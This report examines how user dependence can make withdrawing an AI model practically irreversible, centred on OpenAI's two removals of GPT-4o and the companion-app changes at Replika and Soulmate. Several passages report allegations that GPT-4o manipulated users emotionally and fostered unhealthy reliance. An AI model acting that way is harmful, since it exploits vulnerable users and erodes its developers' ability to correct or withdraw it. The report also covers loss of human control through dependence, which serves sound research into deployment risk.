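# User dependence and lock-in as a source of irreversibility in AI deployment

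## Why might a model be hard to withdraw when its developer can switch it off?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produces by training on text and other data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The company can release the model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, or it can keep them closed, on servers it controls, and let people use the model only through a service.

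Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The developer can get distribution sites to stop further downloads, but copies already on other people's machines stay there, and their owners can pass them on (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, takedowns deter many casual users, though a determined person can still find a copy. Kapoor and colleagues and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) both call the release of open weights "irreversible".

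Closed deployment usually counts as reversible because the developer can turn the model off if something goes wrong. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of use, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. Theft of the weights could therefore make a closed deployment irreversible, but the *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Kapoor and colleagues slightly qualify the developer's power, writing that developers of closed models can block access to them "in theory".

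A developer may be able to switch a model off in theory but find it hard in practice because users depend on it. An early version of this claim appears in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper argues that users may come to depend on what a new model can do, and that the problem grows as more people adopt the model and put it to more sensitive uses. Customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would then press the developer to leave it running. The paper contrasts this with two models that were withdrawn quickly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. Neither had been around long enough for much to be built on it. That fits the claim, but it is weak evidence, since nobody knows how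 hard it would have been to withdraw either model after two years of heavy use.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes why people might keep a system online even when they know they should take it offline. Their firm may earn its revenue from the system, a vital service may run on it, or powerful investors may resist. The decision-makers may also have staked their reputations on the project, which makes it harder for them to admit a problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that keeps the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but finds it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) imagines a more extreme case, in which AI is built into power grids, communications and the financial system, and shutting it down might do civilization-scale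 damage.

### Who can end access to a closed model

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the app sends the text to a data center, where computers run the model and send back an answer. Other companies' software can do the same through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. In both cases, the user receives answers but never the model's weights. Even when customers pay to "fine-tune" a model, or train it further on their own data, the supplier keeps the tuned version, and OpenAI shuts it down on the same schedule as the base model.

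The developer is the most obvious party to withdraw a model, and it can do so partly or completely. O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can call the model, removal of features, bans on certain uses, and full shutdown. A developer could, for example, cut off the general public while leaving emergency services connected.

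A developer can withdraw a model from its own service while a cloud company continues to offer it. Many businesses use models through a host such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. *Model lifecycle*, a policy page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, cautions that Bedrock's end dates may differ from the developers' own. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company's dates apply only to platforms it operates itself. AWS and OpenAI also allow for private agreements under which a customer keeps access after the official end date.

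Governments can force a developer to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It did so, but objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

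Finally, a customer can stop sending requests. This ends only the customer's own use, unless the customer is a company whose product runs on the model. In that case the product's users lose the model too, and some of them may never have known which model it was.

### The words for taking a model away

Withdrawal means ending access to a model in use, for any reason and on anyone's orders. Most withdrawals are routine. The developer announces that it will withdraw the model (deprecation) and later ends access (retirement). The model works as before until the retirement date, after which any software that still calls it gets an error. For example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended a newer model in its place.

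Companies use these terms differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both call a model "deprecated" once they have announced its retirement, but OpenAI calls the final state "shutdown" and AWS calls it "end-of-life". AWS uses "legacy" for a model with a fixed end date, whereas Anthropic uses it for a model that no longer receives updates. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page used "deprecation" for the whole retirement process. Journalists sometimes call a model "deprecated" when it is already no longer available.

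Notice periods also vary. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it, so customers would have the least time to prepare when a model is withdrawn over an urgent safety problem.

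A suspension is a withdrawal meant to be temporary. For example, Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide after the government relaxed its controls. In a rollback, the developer replaces a new version with the earlier one, so users lose the update but keep a working product. This helps only if the earlier version is free of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that where this is unclear, the developer may have to withdraw several versions at once.

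None of these words implies destroying the weights. Anthropic has pledged to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring old models back. Developers can therefore reverse a withdrawal, and sometimes do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it removed a batch of older models from ChatGPT at once. It restored several after users complained, according to VentureBeat.

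### Dependence on a version, a supplier, or AI in general

People who say that they "depend on AI" can mean quite different things, and a withdrawal hurts them differently.

Version dependence is reliance on one particular model. On OpenAI's developer forum, someone making a game worried that the end of gpt-image-1, an image generator, would break the game's visual identity. A newer generator may well draw better pictures, but they will not match the ones already in the game. People can also become attached to how a model converses. Anthropic has a help page for people who miss an older Claude model's manner, with tips for getting similar responses from a newer one. According to the page, the company has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, so anyone attached to a version can expect to lose it fairly soon.

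Supplier dependence is reliance on one company's models and the tools around them. Suppose a travel agency has built its booking assistants with one developer's software, keeps its files there and has trained its staff on that system. The agency may hardly notice when the developer replaces one model with another, but moving to a rival would mean rebuilding the assistants and retraining the staff. Its switching cost is everything it would have to spend or lose in moving. A customer is locked in when that cost keeps it on a product it would not choose if it were starting again. Lock-in can also involve tools built around the models. OpenAI plans to close Agent Builder, a tool for assembling automated assistants, on 30 November 2026, and customers who built on it will have to move their work even if they are happy with the underlying model.

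General dependence is reliance on AI of some kind, whoever makes it. For example, a clinic may have used AI software to write up its consultations for years. The doctors no longer have time to write their own notes, and the younger ones never learned to do it quickly. The clinic could change suppliers next month with some complaints, but it could not easily manage without any such software.

Users who depend on a particular version or supplier can buy a substitute, though switching takes work. The game developer can redraw the art with another generator, and the travel agency can rebuild on a rival's system. Another AI model would not solve the clinic's problem, because the clinic would still rely on AI. Only people with the skill and time to do the work could replace the software, and a clinic that has lost them needs months or years to get them back. The *International AI Safety Report*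 calls the extreme case "passive loss of control", in which society relies so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes.

Which of these levels matters depends on the reason for the withdrawal. If a defect is confined to one model, its users can switch to another, but switching doesn't help if every leading model shares the defect. The dispute over Fable 5 came close to this second case. Anthropic argued that the weakness that alarmed the government was of a kind found across the industry, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its argument shows how an order against one model could in principle grow into an order against most of them.

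No single developer can decide to withdraw AI in general; that decision falls to governments or to the industry acting together. In *The Closing Window*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) considers what could make governments lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates each threat by how hard it would be to reverse. The release of a catastrophically dangerous model is rated "almost impossible" to reverse, and societal dependence is one step lower, at "difficult". These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. Barnett also points out that restraint would be less of a sacrifice if people could keep using the models they already have.

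### Withdrawal cost, withdrawal time and practical irreversibility

Two quantities describe how hard a model is to withdraw. Withdrawal loss is the total loss to everyone affected, including the developer's lost revenue, the hours customers spend repairing broken software, work that people cannot recover, and distress. Withdrawal time is the time between the decision to withdraw a model and the end of its use.

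Giving customers two months' notice lets them test a replacement, which reduces the disruption, but any problem with the model continues for those two months. An abrupt cutoff stops the harm sooner but breaks customers' software, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. Giving notice is plainly better for a routine retirement. When the model is dangerous, the developer has to weigh the harm of leaving it running against the harm of shutting it off abruptly.

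A change is practically irreversible when people could physically undo it, but only with losses or delays that those in charge will not or cannot accept. Whether a change meets this definition depends on who is in charge and what they stand to gain. A company that would never withdraw a popular model over a minor flaw might withdraw it within an hour over a serious one. A hospital that cannot manage without a system today might manage next year, if it keeps a fallback and trains its staff to use it. Practical irreversibility therefore varies in degree and can come and go, unlike the spread of published weights. People disagree about whether it should be called "irreversible" at all.

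### Why the word matters

The dispute matters because rules about risk often treat irreversible harm as a special case. The best known is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason "for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

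The principle covers damage that is serious or irreversible, so read literally, it applies to irreversible damage even if nobody has shown that it is serious. If harm is moderate and reversible, a government may reasonably wait for better evidence and repair the damage later. Once it classes the harm as irreversible, it can no longer justify waiting on those grounds, and under the principle it should take affordable measures before there is proof.

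User dependence changes when a developer has to be careful. If withdrawal is easy, the developer can release a model to millions of people, watch what happens and pull it if the results are bad. Uncertainty is then a reason to try the model, since the trial produces evidence. If users will depend on the model so much by the time the evidence arrives that withdrawing it would be unbearable, the developer has to be careful earlier, when deciding how widely and how fast to deploy. Keeping the choice open would then have value in itself, which economists call option value.

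The analogy needs some care. The Rio text is about the environment and addresses states, which are to apply it "according to their capabilities", and it asks only for cost-effective measures. More importantly, it uses "irreversible" to describe damage, whereas dependence makes a deployment hard to undo. An irreversible deployment does no damage if the model is harmless. The worry is that a model will turn out to be harmful after people have come to rely on it too much to give it up.

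The likelihood of that combination depends on several assumptions in the claim. Does dependence deepen the longer a model is in use, or do frequent replacements keep users from settling? When developers and governments have tried to withdraw popular models, how long did it take, who bore the cost, and did any of them back down? How much of the difficulty disappears once a decent substitute is available, and what happens where there is none? Is there a level of expense at which someone deciding on a release should treat withdrawal as impossible?

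## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default, the model that answered unless the user picked another. It remained the default for 451 days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that no other default has lasted as long, apart from the original ChatGPT model. By the summer of 2025, some people had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year.

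OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and again in February 2026. It reversed the first removal but not the second, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what makes a developer back down.

### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o with it in ChatGPT, without notice and with no way for users to switch back. According to Wu, OpenAI's presenters asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch event.

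The removal affected consumers. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported that companies on the Enterprise plan and developers using the API could still access all the older models. OpenAI told the outlet it did not "currently plan to deprecate older models" in the API. The company seems to have expected that businesses, but not people chatting in the app, would need continuity.

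Protests began within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit, users told him that the new model was stupider and asked for the old one back. Within about a day he promised that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could still choose GPT-4o. It returned a few days later only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder noted, and free users never got it back.

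Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal a "miss". Altman pledged on X to give "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever decided to retire GPT-4o, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) later noted. But he never promised to keep the model permanently. In the Reddit session, he said OpenAI would watch how much people used the older models before deciding how long to offer them.

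### From the menu to retirement

GPT-4o was back in the menu, but from September 2025 users who selected it did not always get an answer from it. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On 27 September Turley confirmed on X that the system could switch models mid-chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional.

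OpenAI described this as a safety measure. To users who valued GPT-4o for emotional support, it was a partial withdrawal, because they could no longer use the model for some of the conversations they wanted to have with it. They started another petition, this time asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o.

OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, announcing that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It explained that it had used feedback from users who liked GPT-4o to improve the personality of the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all users had already moved to GPT-5.2. By its count, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some people and said it had not made the decision lightly.

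Users had 15 days to prepare, and it is debatable whether that counts as "plenty of notice." OpenAI has since given more notice for other models that few people used. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company announced in May 2026 that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and the reasoning model o3 after 90.

This time OpenAI did not relent. It removed GPT-4o from ordinary chats on 13 February, 190 days after the first removal. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could still use GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, assistants that customers configure for their own purposes. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to the same page, so anyone who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 for its improved personality had to move again within four weeks of GPT-4o's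 removal.

### The versions in the API

Developers lost GPT-4o more gradually. OpenAI offered it through the API in several versions, each with its own end date. Most were snapshots, which are dated versions that do not change, but chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version then running in ChatGPT. The table lists the dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page alongside the two removals from ChatGPT.

| Version or service | Announced | End of access | Notice |
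|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, snapshot of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 (planned) | 184 days |
| API, snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 days |

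The end of chatgpt-4o-latest mattered because OpenAI had kept changing GPT-4o during 2025 but, as Wu points out, never published a dated snapshot of the later versions. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024. After February 2026 developers could still call a model named GPT-4o, but it was not the one ChatGPT users had been talking to in summer 2025. OpenAI said that nothing was changing in the API "at this time", but that was little comfort to anyone attached to the later version.

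OpenAI advised developers to move from chatgpt-4o-latest to a version of GPT-5.1 made for chat. In April it scheduled that version to shut down too, on 23 July, about five months after chatgpt-4o-latest.

By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had dropped the May 2024 snapshot from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the snapshot was shut down on schedule. OpenAI announced the end of the two remaining snapshots only three months ahead, half its usual minimum notice for generally available models, and this has drawn complaints. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, notes that OpenAI gave no reason and that the last weeks of the notice period fall over Christmas and New Year. Someone on OpenAI's developer forum started a thread about a shutdown "without required notice". A few specialized models related to GPT-4o will stay available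 slightly longer, including a speech-to-text model due to close on 26 February 2027.

If OpenAI keeps to these dates, the last general-purpose snapshot of GPT-4o will end 525 days after the model was first removed from ChatGPT. Most of this delay was ordinary notice to developers, so user resistance does not explain all of it. The notice period for developers started later because OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it had no plans to end GPT-4o in the API.

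### The campaign to get GPT-4o back

The protests continued after February. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), covers the campaign up to 11 October 2026. The largest petition, to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API, dates from April 2025, before the first removal, and had 23,930 signatures by the time of the article. On 28 February 2026, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, bringing several hundred paper cranes and printed messages from users GPT-4o had helped.

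Because OpenAI showed no sign of bringing the model back, some campaigners began asking for its weights. A petition of 2 February proposed that OpenAI release them under a license for non-commercial research, but it had only 472 signatures by October. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use, or at least to promise not to delete the weights.

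In the latest proposal, posted on 7 October, an X user called BlueBeba asks OpenAI to adopt an archiving policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable license. OpenAI could keep its training data, training methods and internal tools private. BlueBeba argues that OpenAI would then not have to pay to run the model. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners.

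Publishing the weights would let people who depend on this version run it for as long as they liked, but OpenAI could never withdraw the model again. The coalition replies that OpenAI's own safety assessment of August 2024 rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. But that assessment came before the March 2025 version, and its ratings have little to do with the main complaint in the lawsuits against OpenAI, which is the model's emotional influence on users over long conversations.

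### What the protesters said they had lost

Three researchers have analyzed public posts about GPT-4o's removal. Their percentages describe only the people who posted, so they don't measure what share of all users was upset.

Lai (2026) studied the first protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a paper presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The study covers 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten possible signs of reliance on the model. About 13% of the posts showed reliance on GPT-4o as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency. About 27% showed relational attachment, in which the writer treated the model as a friend or companion, and 6.3% showed both. More than half showed none of the ten signs.

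The 13% probably overstates how many people needed GPT-4o for their work. The researchers found productivity or task automation in only 55 posts, or 3.7%. They coded another 143 posts as "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued, confident or understood. This category is part of instrumental dependency in Lai's codebook, though it sounds closer to attachment.

Two users whom Lai quotes suffered very different losses. A creative professional described GPT-4o as a business partner and its sudden removal as "a huge blow to business". Another user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The professional might eventually get good work out of a different model, with some effort. Rui's user would accept no substitute, because a companion that ran on another model would be somebody else. This is pure version dependence, which improvements in newer models would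 not relieve.

Lai also asked why private disappointment had turned into organized protest, and attributed the change to the loss of choice. Lai searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice, and separately for language about rights, consent and fair treatment. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. There was no clear difference in how often the two groups mentioned friendship or grief. The link to rights was strongest in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% of which used such language.

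That last percentage comes from only 31 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive. The 41 posts with milder complaints about lost choice mentioned rights no more often than posts with no such complaint. The search phrases also missed most of the complaints about choice that human readers had identified. All 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of them, so a few prolific people could have produced much of the pattern. Finally, saying that a company "forced" a change is already close to complaining about rights, so the two measures may partly overlap.

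If Lai is nevertheless right, a developer could reduce protest by changing how it withdraws a model, even if users remain just as attached. Advance notice alone would not be enough, because it warns users about a decision without giving them a say in it. The protest grew after OpenAI gave notice in January 2026, which is at least consistent with this.

Wu followed the protest for longer, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting rose sharply after OpenAI announced the retirement and peaked around 13 February. About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way the model wrote and responded, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11% mentioned personal support in work, study or daily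 life, or a shared history of working together. A post could count toward two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The protesters wanted more than the model's return. Just under half of the posts made a specific demand. Of those, 46% called on OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions, slightly more than the 42% that asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. 21% objected to OpenAI's changes to the model's behavior while it was still available, including the routing of sensitive chats. Hardly any asked for compensation.

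Wu, an independent researcher, used a language model to sort the posts, which is a clear weakness of the study. The model was GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. So far Wu has checked its reliability only for the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, where five models and one human coder agreed moderately well. Wu has not yet checked the themes and demands, so small differences between categories mean little. As in the earlier study, the most active accounts may dominate the results, because the average account posted almost ten times.

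Both studies found that protesters seldom discussed moving to another product. In Wu's data, only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between two responses to a worsening service, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of change). Lai suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system had only voice, because they could not imagine taking it elsewhere. Another explanation is that people who had happily switched to a rival had little reason to post under #keep4o, so a study of the hashtag would miss them.

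The smallest study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), compared Japanese and English reactions in 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to see themselves through their relationships while English speakers think of themselves as more independent. This explanation goes well beyond the data, because the study did not measure how users saw themselves. The gap could equally reflect who uses X in each language or what people consider normal to post there.

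Naito argues that once users are attached to a model, they will experience even a safety update as the loss of a companion, so developers and regulators can intervene only for a limited period. The posts he collected show that users' distress was real and arrived quickly, but not that intervention became harder, because he stopped collecting them before OpenAI had finished responding. OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw the model is a better test of that claim, and its outcome counted against the strong version.

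### What 0.1% of users amounts to

OpenAI's best argument for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it. AI CERTs puts the number of ChatGPT users at about 800 million, so 0.1% would still be about 800,000 people. The true figure may well be lower. OpenAI did not say which users it counted, and if it counted only those who open ChatGPT on a given day, the total is smaller than 800 million.

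More importantly, most ChatGPT users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Free users still counted toward the total. The petition of 2 February made this objection and added that paying users had to switch back to GPT-4o by hand, because ChatGPT kept moving them to GPT-5. If, for illustration, one user in twenty pays, the 0.1% of all users that OpenAI reported would be 2% of those who had a choice, which is still a small minority.

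A daily count also misses people who used the model once or twice a week, and it doesn't distinguish someone who preferred GPT-4o for drafting emails from someone who relied on it through a depression. The harm from the withdrawal depends on how many people lose something and how much each of them loses. OpenAI's figure covers only the number of people, and the studies of #keep4o describe individual losses only for people who chose to post.

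The protesters were also few. Even if everyone who signed the main petition was still a daily user, they would make up about 3% of the 800,000, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study would make up less than 1%. Most of the people still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026 apparently neither signed nor posted. They may have moved to a newer model without much trouble or been unhappy and kept it to themselves, but no study has surveyed them.

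### Why OpenAI held firm the second time

The amount of protest alone does not explain the difference. By Wu's count, people posted more in February 2026 than in August 2025, but OpenAI gave in only in August. The hashtag was new in August, so the count may miss some early complaints, including those on Reddit.

A likelier reason is that fewer people still relied on GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI removed what had been the default model for every app user without a business plan. By January, GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for almost six months. New users had started on the newer models, and free users had been forced to adapt. OpenAI cited the decline in use but did not say that its own decisions had contributed to it, which they almost certainly had. Making GPT-4o a paid option that people had to select seems to have reduced dependence on it before the final removal, whether or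 not OpenAI intended this.

OpenAI also says that it had better substitutes by then. Many protesters had found GPT-5 cold and less creative, but later models let users pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the replies were. But in more than a quarter of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, protesters said that nothing else matched it. OpenAI and the protesters could both be right if the newer models satisfied the people who had already switched, and most of those still using GPT-4o were people whom no newer model would satisfy. This is an inference, as there is no survey of why people stopped using GPT-4o.

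The most visible change was that OpenAI gave notice, but 15 days is too short to explain much by itself. Altman's remarks in August may have mattered more, because attentive users could tell from them that OpenAI was keeping GPT-4o only provisionally. OpenAI later said some users had asked for more time to move their creative work to a newer model. On that view, restoring GPT-4o gave users the transition period OpenAI should have offered at the start.

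The last explanation is legal risk. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users emotionally. Keeping the model in service could have added to the company's liability. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the lawsuits, so their influence on the decision is a guess. There are signs, however, that people at OpenAI were concerned about safety. The company had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Wu reports that in November a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts on X as roon, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. The post does not establish company policy, but it shows that at least one employee wanted the model gone for reasons other than low demand.

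These explanations could all be true, and two attempts to remove one model are not enough to tell them apart. The dates show only that the backlash delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal from ChatGPT by about six months and did not prevent it. Users' attachment was strong enough to change OpenAI's timetable when the company replaced the model without warning and many disliked the replacement, but not after most users had moved on.

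OpenAI also lost little by delaying the withdrawal and giving subscribers their model back, because it had announced no urgent danger in August and was still running GPT-4o for businesses. It might have refused if it had believed that the model was causing serious harm, and it is unclear from this case whether the protesters would then have succeeded. If they had, they would have spent those six months using a model that its own developer considered dangerous.

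## Why do people become attached to a model, and can the same traits make it unsafe?

People seldom become attached to a chatbot in one conversation. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 people who used Replika, an app that gives each user an AI friend or partner. Their relationships mostly formed gradually, though users differed a lot in how much they confided. Several things build up in such a relationship, and only some of them can carry over to a new model.

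Attachment usually starts when someone mentions a worry and the chatbot answers warmly and without judging. According to research summarized in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), this makes it easier to mention something more private next time, which deepens both the relationship and the user's reliance on it. The chatbot is also available at any hour and replies at once, which few friends can do.

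A stable persona helps people become attached to a model. Lai cites studies in which people treated chatbots more like social partners when the chatbots had a name, a voice and a consistent character. Consistency also lets users predict how a chatbot will react, and De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) propose in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that trust depends on this predictability.

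Users and chatbots also accumulate a shared history. A chatbot that can draw on past chats may ask how a job interview went, and some users develop running jokes or a private language with it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts complaints that GPT-5 had lost this rapport and could not follow the language users had built with GPT-4o. Users also learn which prompts get the answers they like, and some of the people Lai studied had put a lot of work into this.

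### What can move to another model

The history is mostly text, so a user who can export it can give it to another model, along with a written description of the persona. The user can also reuse prompts, but a prompt tuned to one model's quirks may work less well on another.

The model's way of responding is harder to move than the chat history, because it comes from the weights and the developer's settings, which users don't have. A new model can read the old chats and still sound different. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people considered a change in someone's morality or personality more disruptive to identity than a change in memories. If users judge chatbots the same way, the chats they can take with them matter less than the way the model responds.

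When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others grieved for it as dead. Lai, summarizing research by Jaime Banks of Syracuse University, explains that users' responses depended partly on whether they thought of the companion as portable or as bound to the app. Saving the same chat logs could therefore help one user keep a companion but leave another feeling that it had died.

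The supplier also affects how much users can transfer to another service. New Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance dropped the companion feature from its chatbot Doubao. ByteDance gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Sixth Tone reported, but the two apps' servers were not connected. Alibaba closed Qwen's companion feature the same day without a grace period.

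### What happened when companion apps changed or closed

Soulmate's users learned that the app was in trouble a few days before they lost access. Banks saw them discussing it online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered open-ended questions about what they were losing and how they were coping. Most described a complicated experience, which they compared to a death or considered an actual death. Syracuse University reports that a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

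The study gives a good account of what such a loss can feel like. It provides little evidence of how common severe distress was, because the participants volunteered and the study had no rating scale or comparison group. It also cannot show whether the grief faded over the following months.

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority objected that minors could access sexual content. Companions that had responded to sexual advances now answered "let's change the subject." Users had no warning, and many said their companion's whole personality had changed.

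De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts by 3,784 users in Reddit communities about Replika, covering January and February 2023. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. Before the change, users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterward they wrote 141 negative and 60 positive. Because the total number of posts had quadrupled, the share of negative posts is more informative than the count. That share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022.

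The two years differed by 1.84 standard deviations, which is very large. But this compares days of forum posts, so it doesn't measure how upset the average user was. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, they found explicit sadness in 65. In 60 of these posts, the writers linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to losing it altogether.

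Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Some users were clearly in serious distress, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Posts mentioning refunds became far more common, rising from 3 to 321.

Negative posts remained more common than before almost every day until the data ended in late February. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February restore their original companions. The study therefore shows that the reaction lasted for nearly a month, but not whether it would have faded if Luka had not restored the companions.

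Reddit posts cannot prove that the change caused the distress, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 320 people who used various companion apps. Participants imagined that their app had been updated that day. Some read that their companion behaved as before, while others read that it had turned cold and rejected them. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with an unchanged companion rated their mourning at 8 on average, and those with a cold one at 51. The average was 39 when the company also offered to restore the old companion. Because the update was imaginary, these figures measure what people expected to feel.

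In another experiment, closer to an ordinary model replacement, some participants imagined a companion that had simply become better at understanding language and staying on topic. They rated their mourning at 21, compared with 14 for an unchanged companion. The loss was small, but it suggests that developers cannot assume attached users will welcome a better model.

Withdrawing access to a model can be the right decision even when it distresses users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending access is often essential, and that much of the trauma comes from doing it abruptly. Its example is the ban on minors at Character.AI, a companion service. The paper describes the ban as much needed, though some users called it "absolute hell".

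### How many people rely emotionally on general chatbots

Replika and Soulmate were built for companionship, but most people use ChatGPT for other things, so attachment should be rarer there. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

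That figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its method also flags harmless ones. But the company was looking for attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being, so it may not have counted someone who loves talking to ChatGPT and also has a full life. That person could still be very upset to lose a model. OpenAI also published the estimate in October 2025, after most users had already lost GPT-4o.

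Earlier research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users. They analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long experiment with 981 people. The New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not establish that heavy use caused the problems, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

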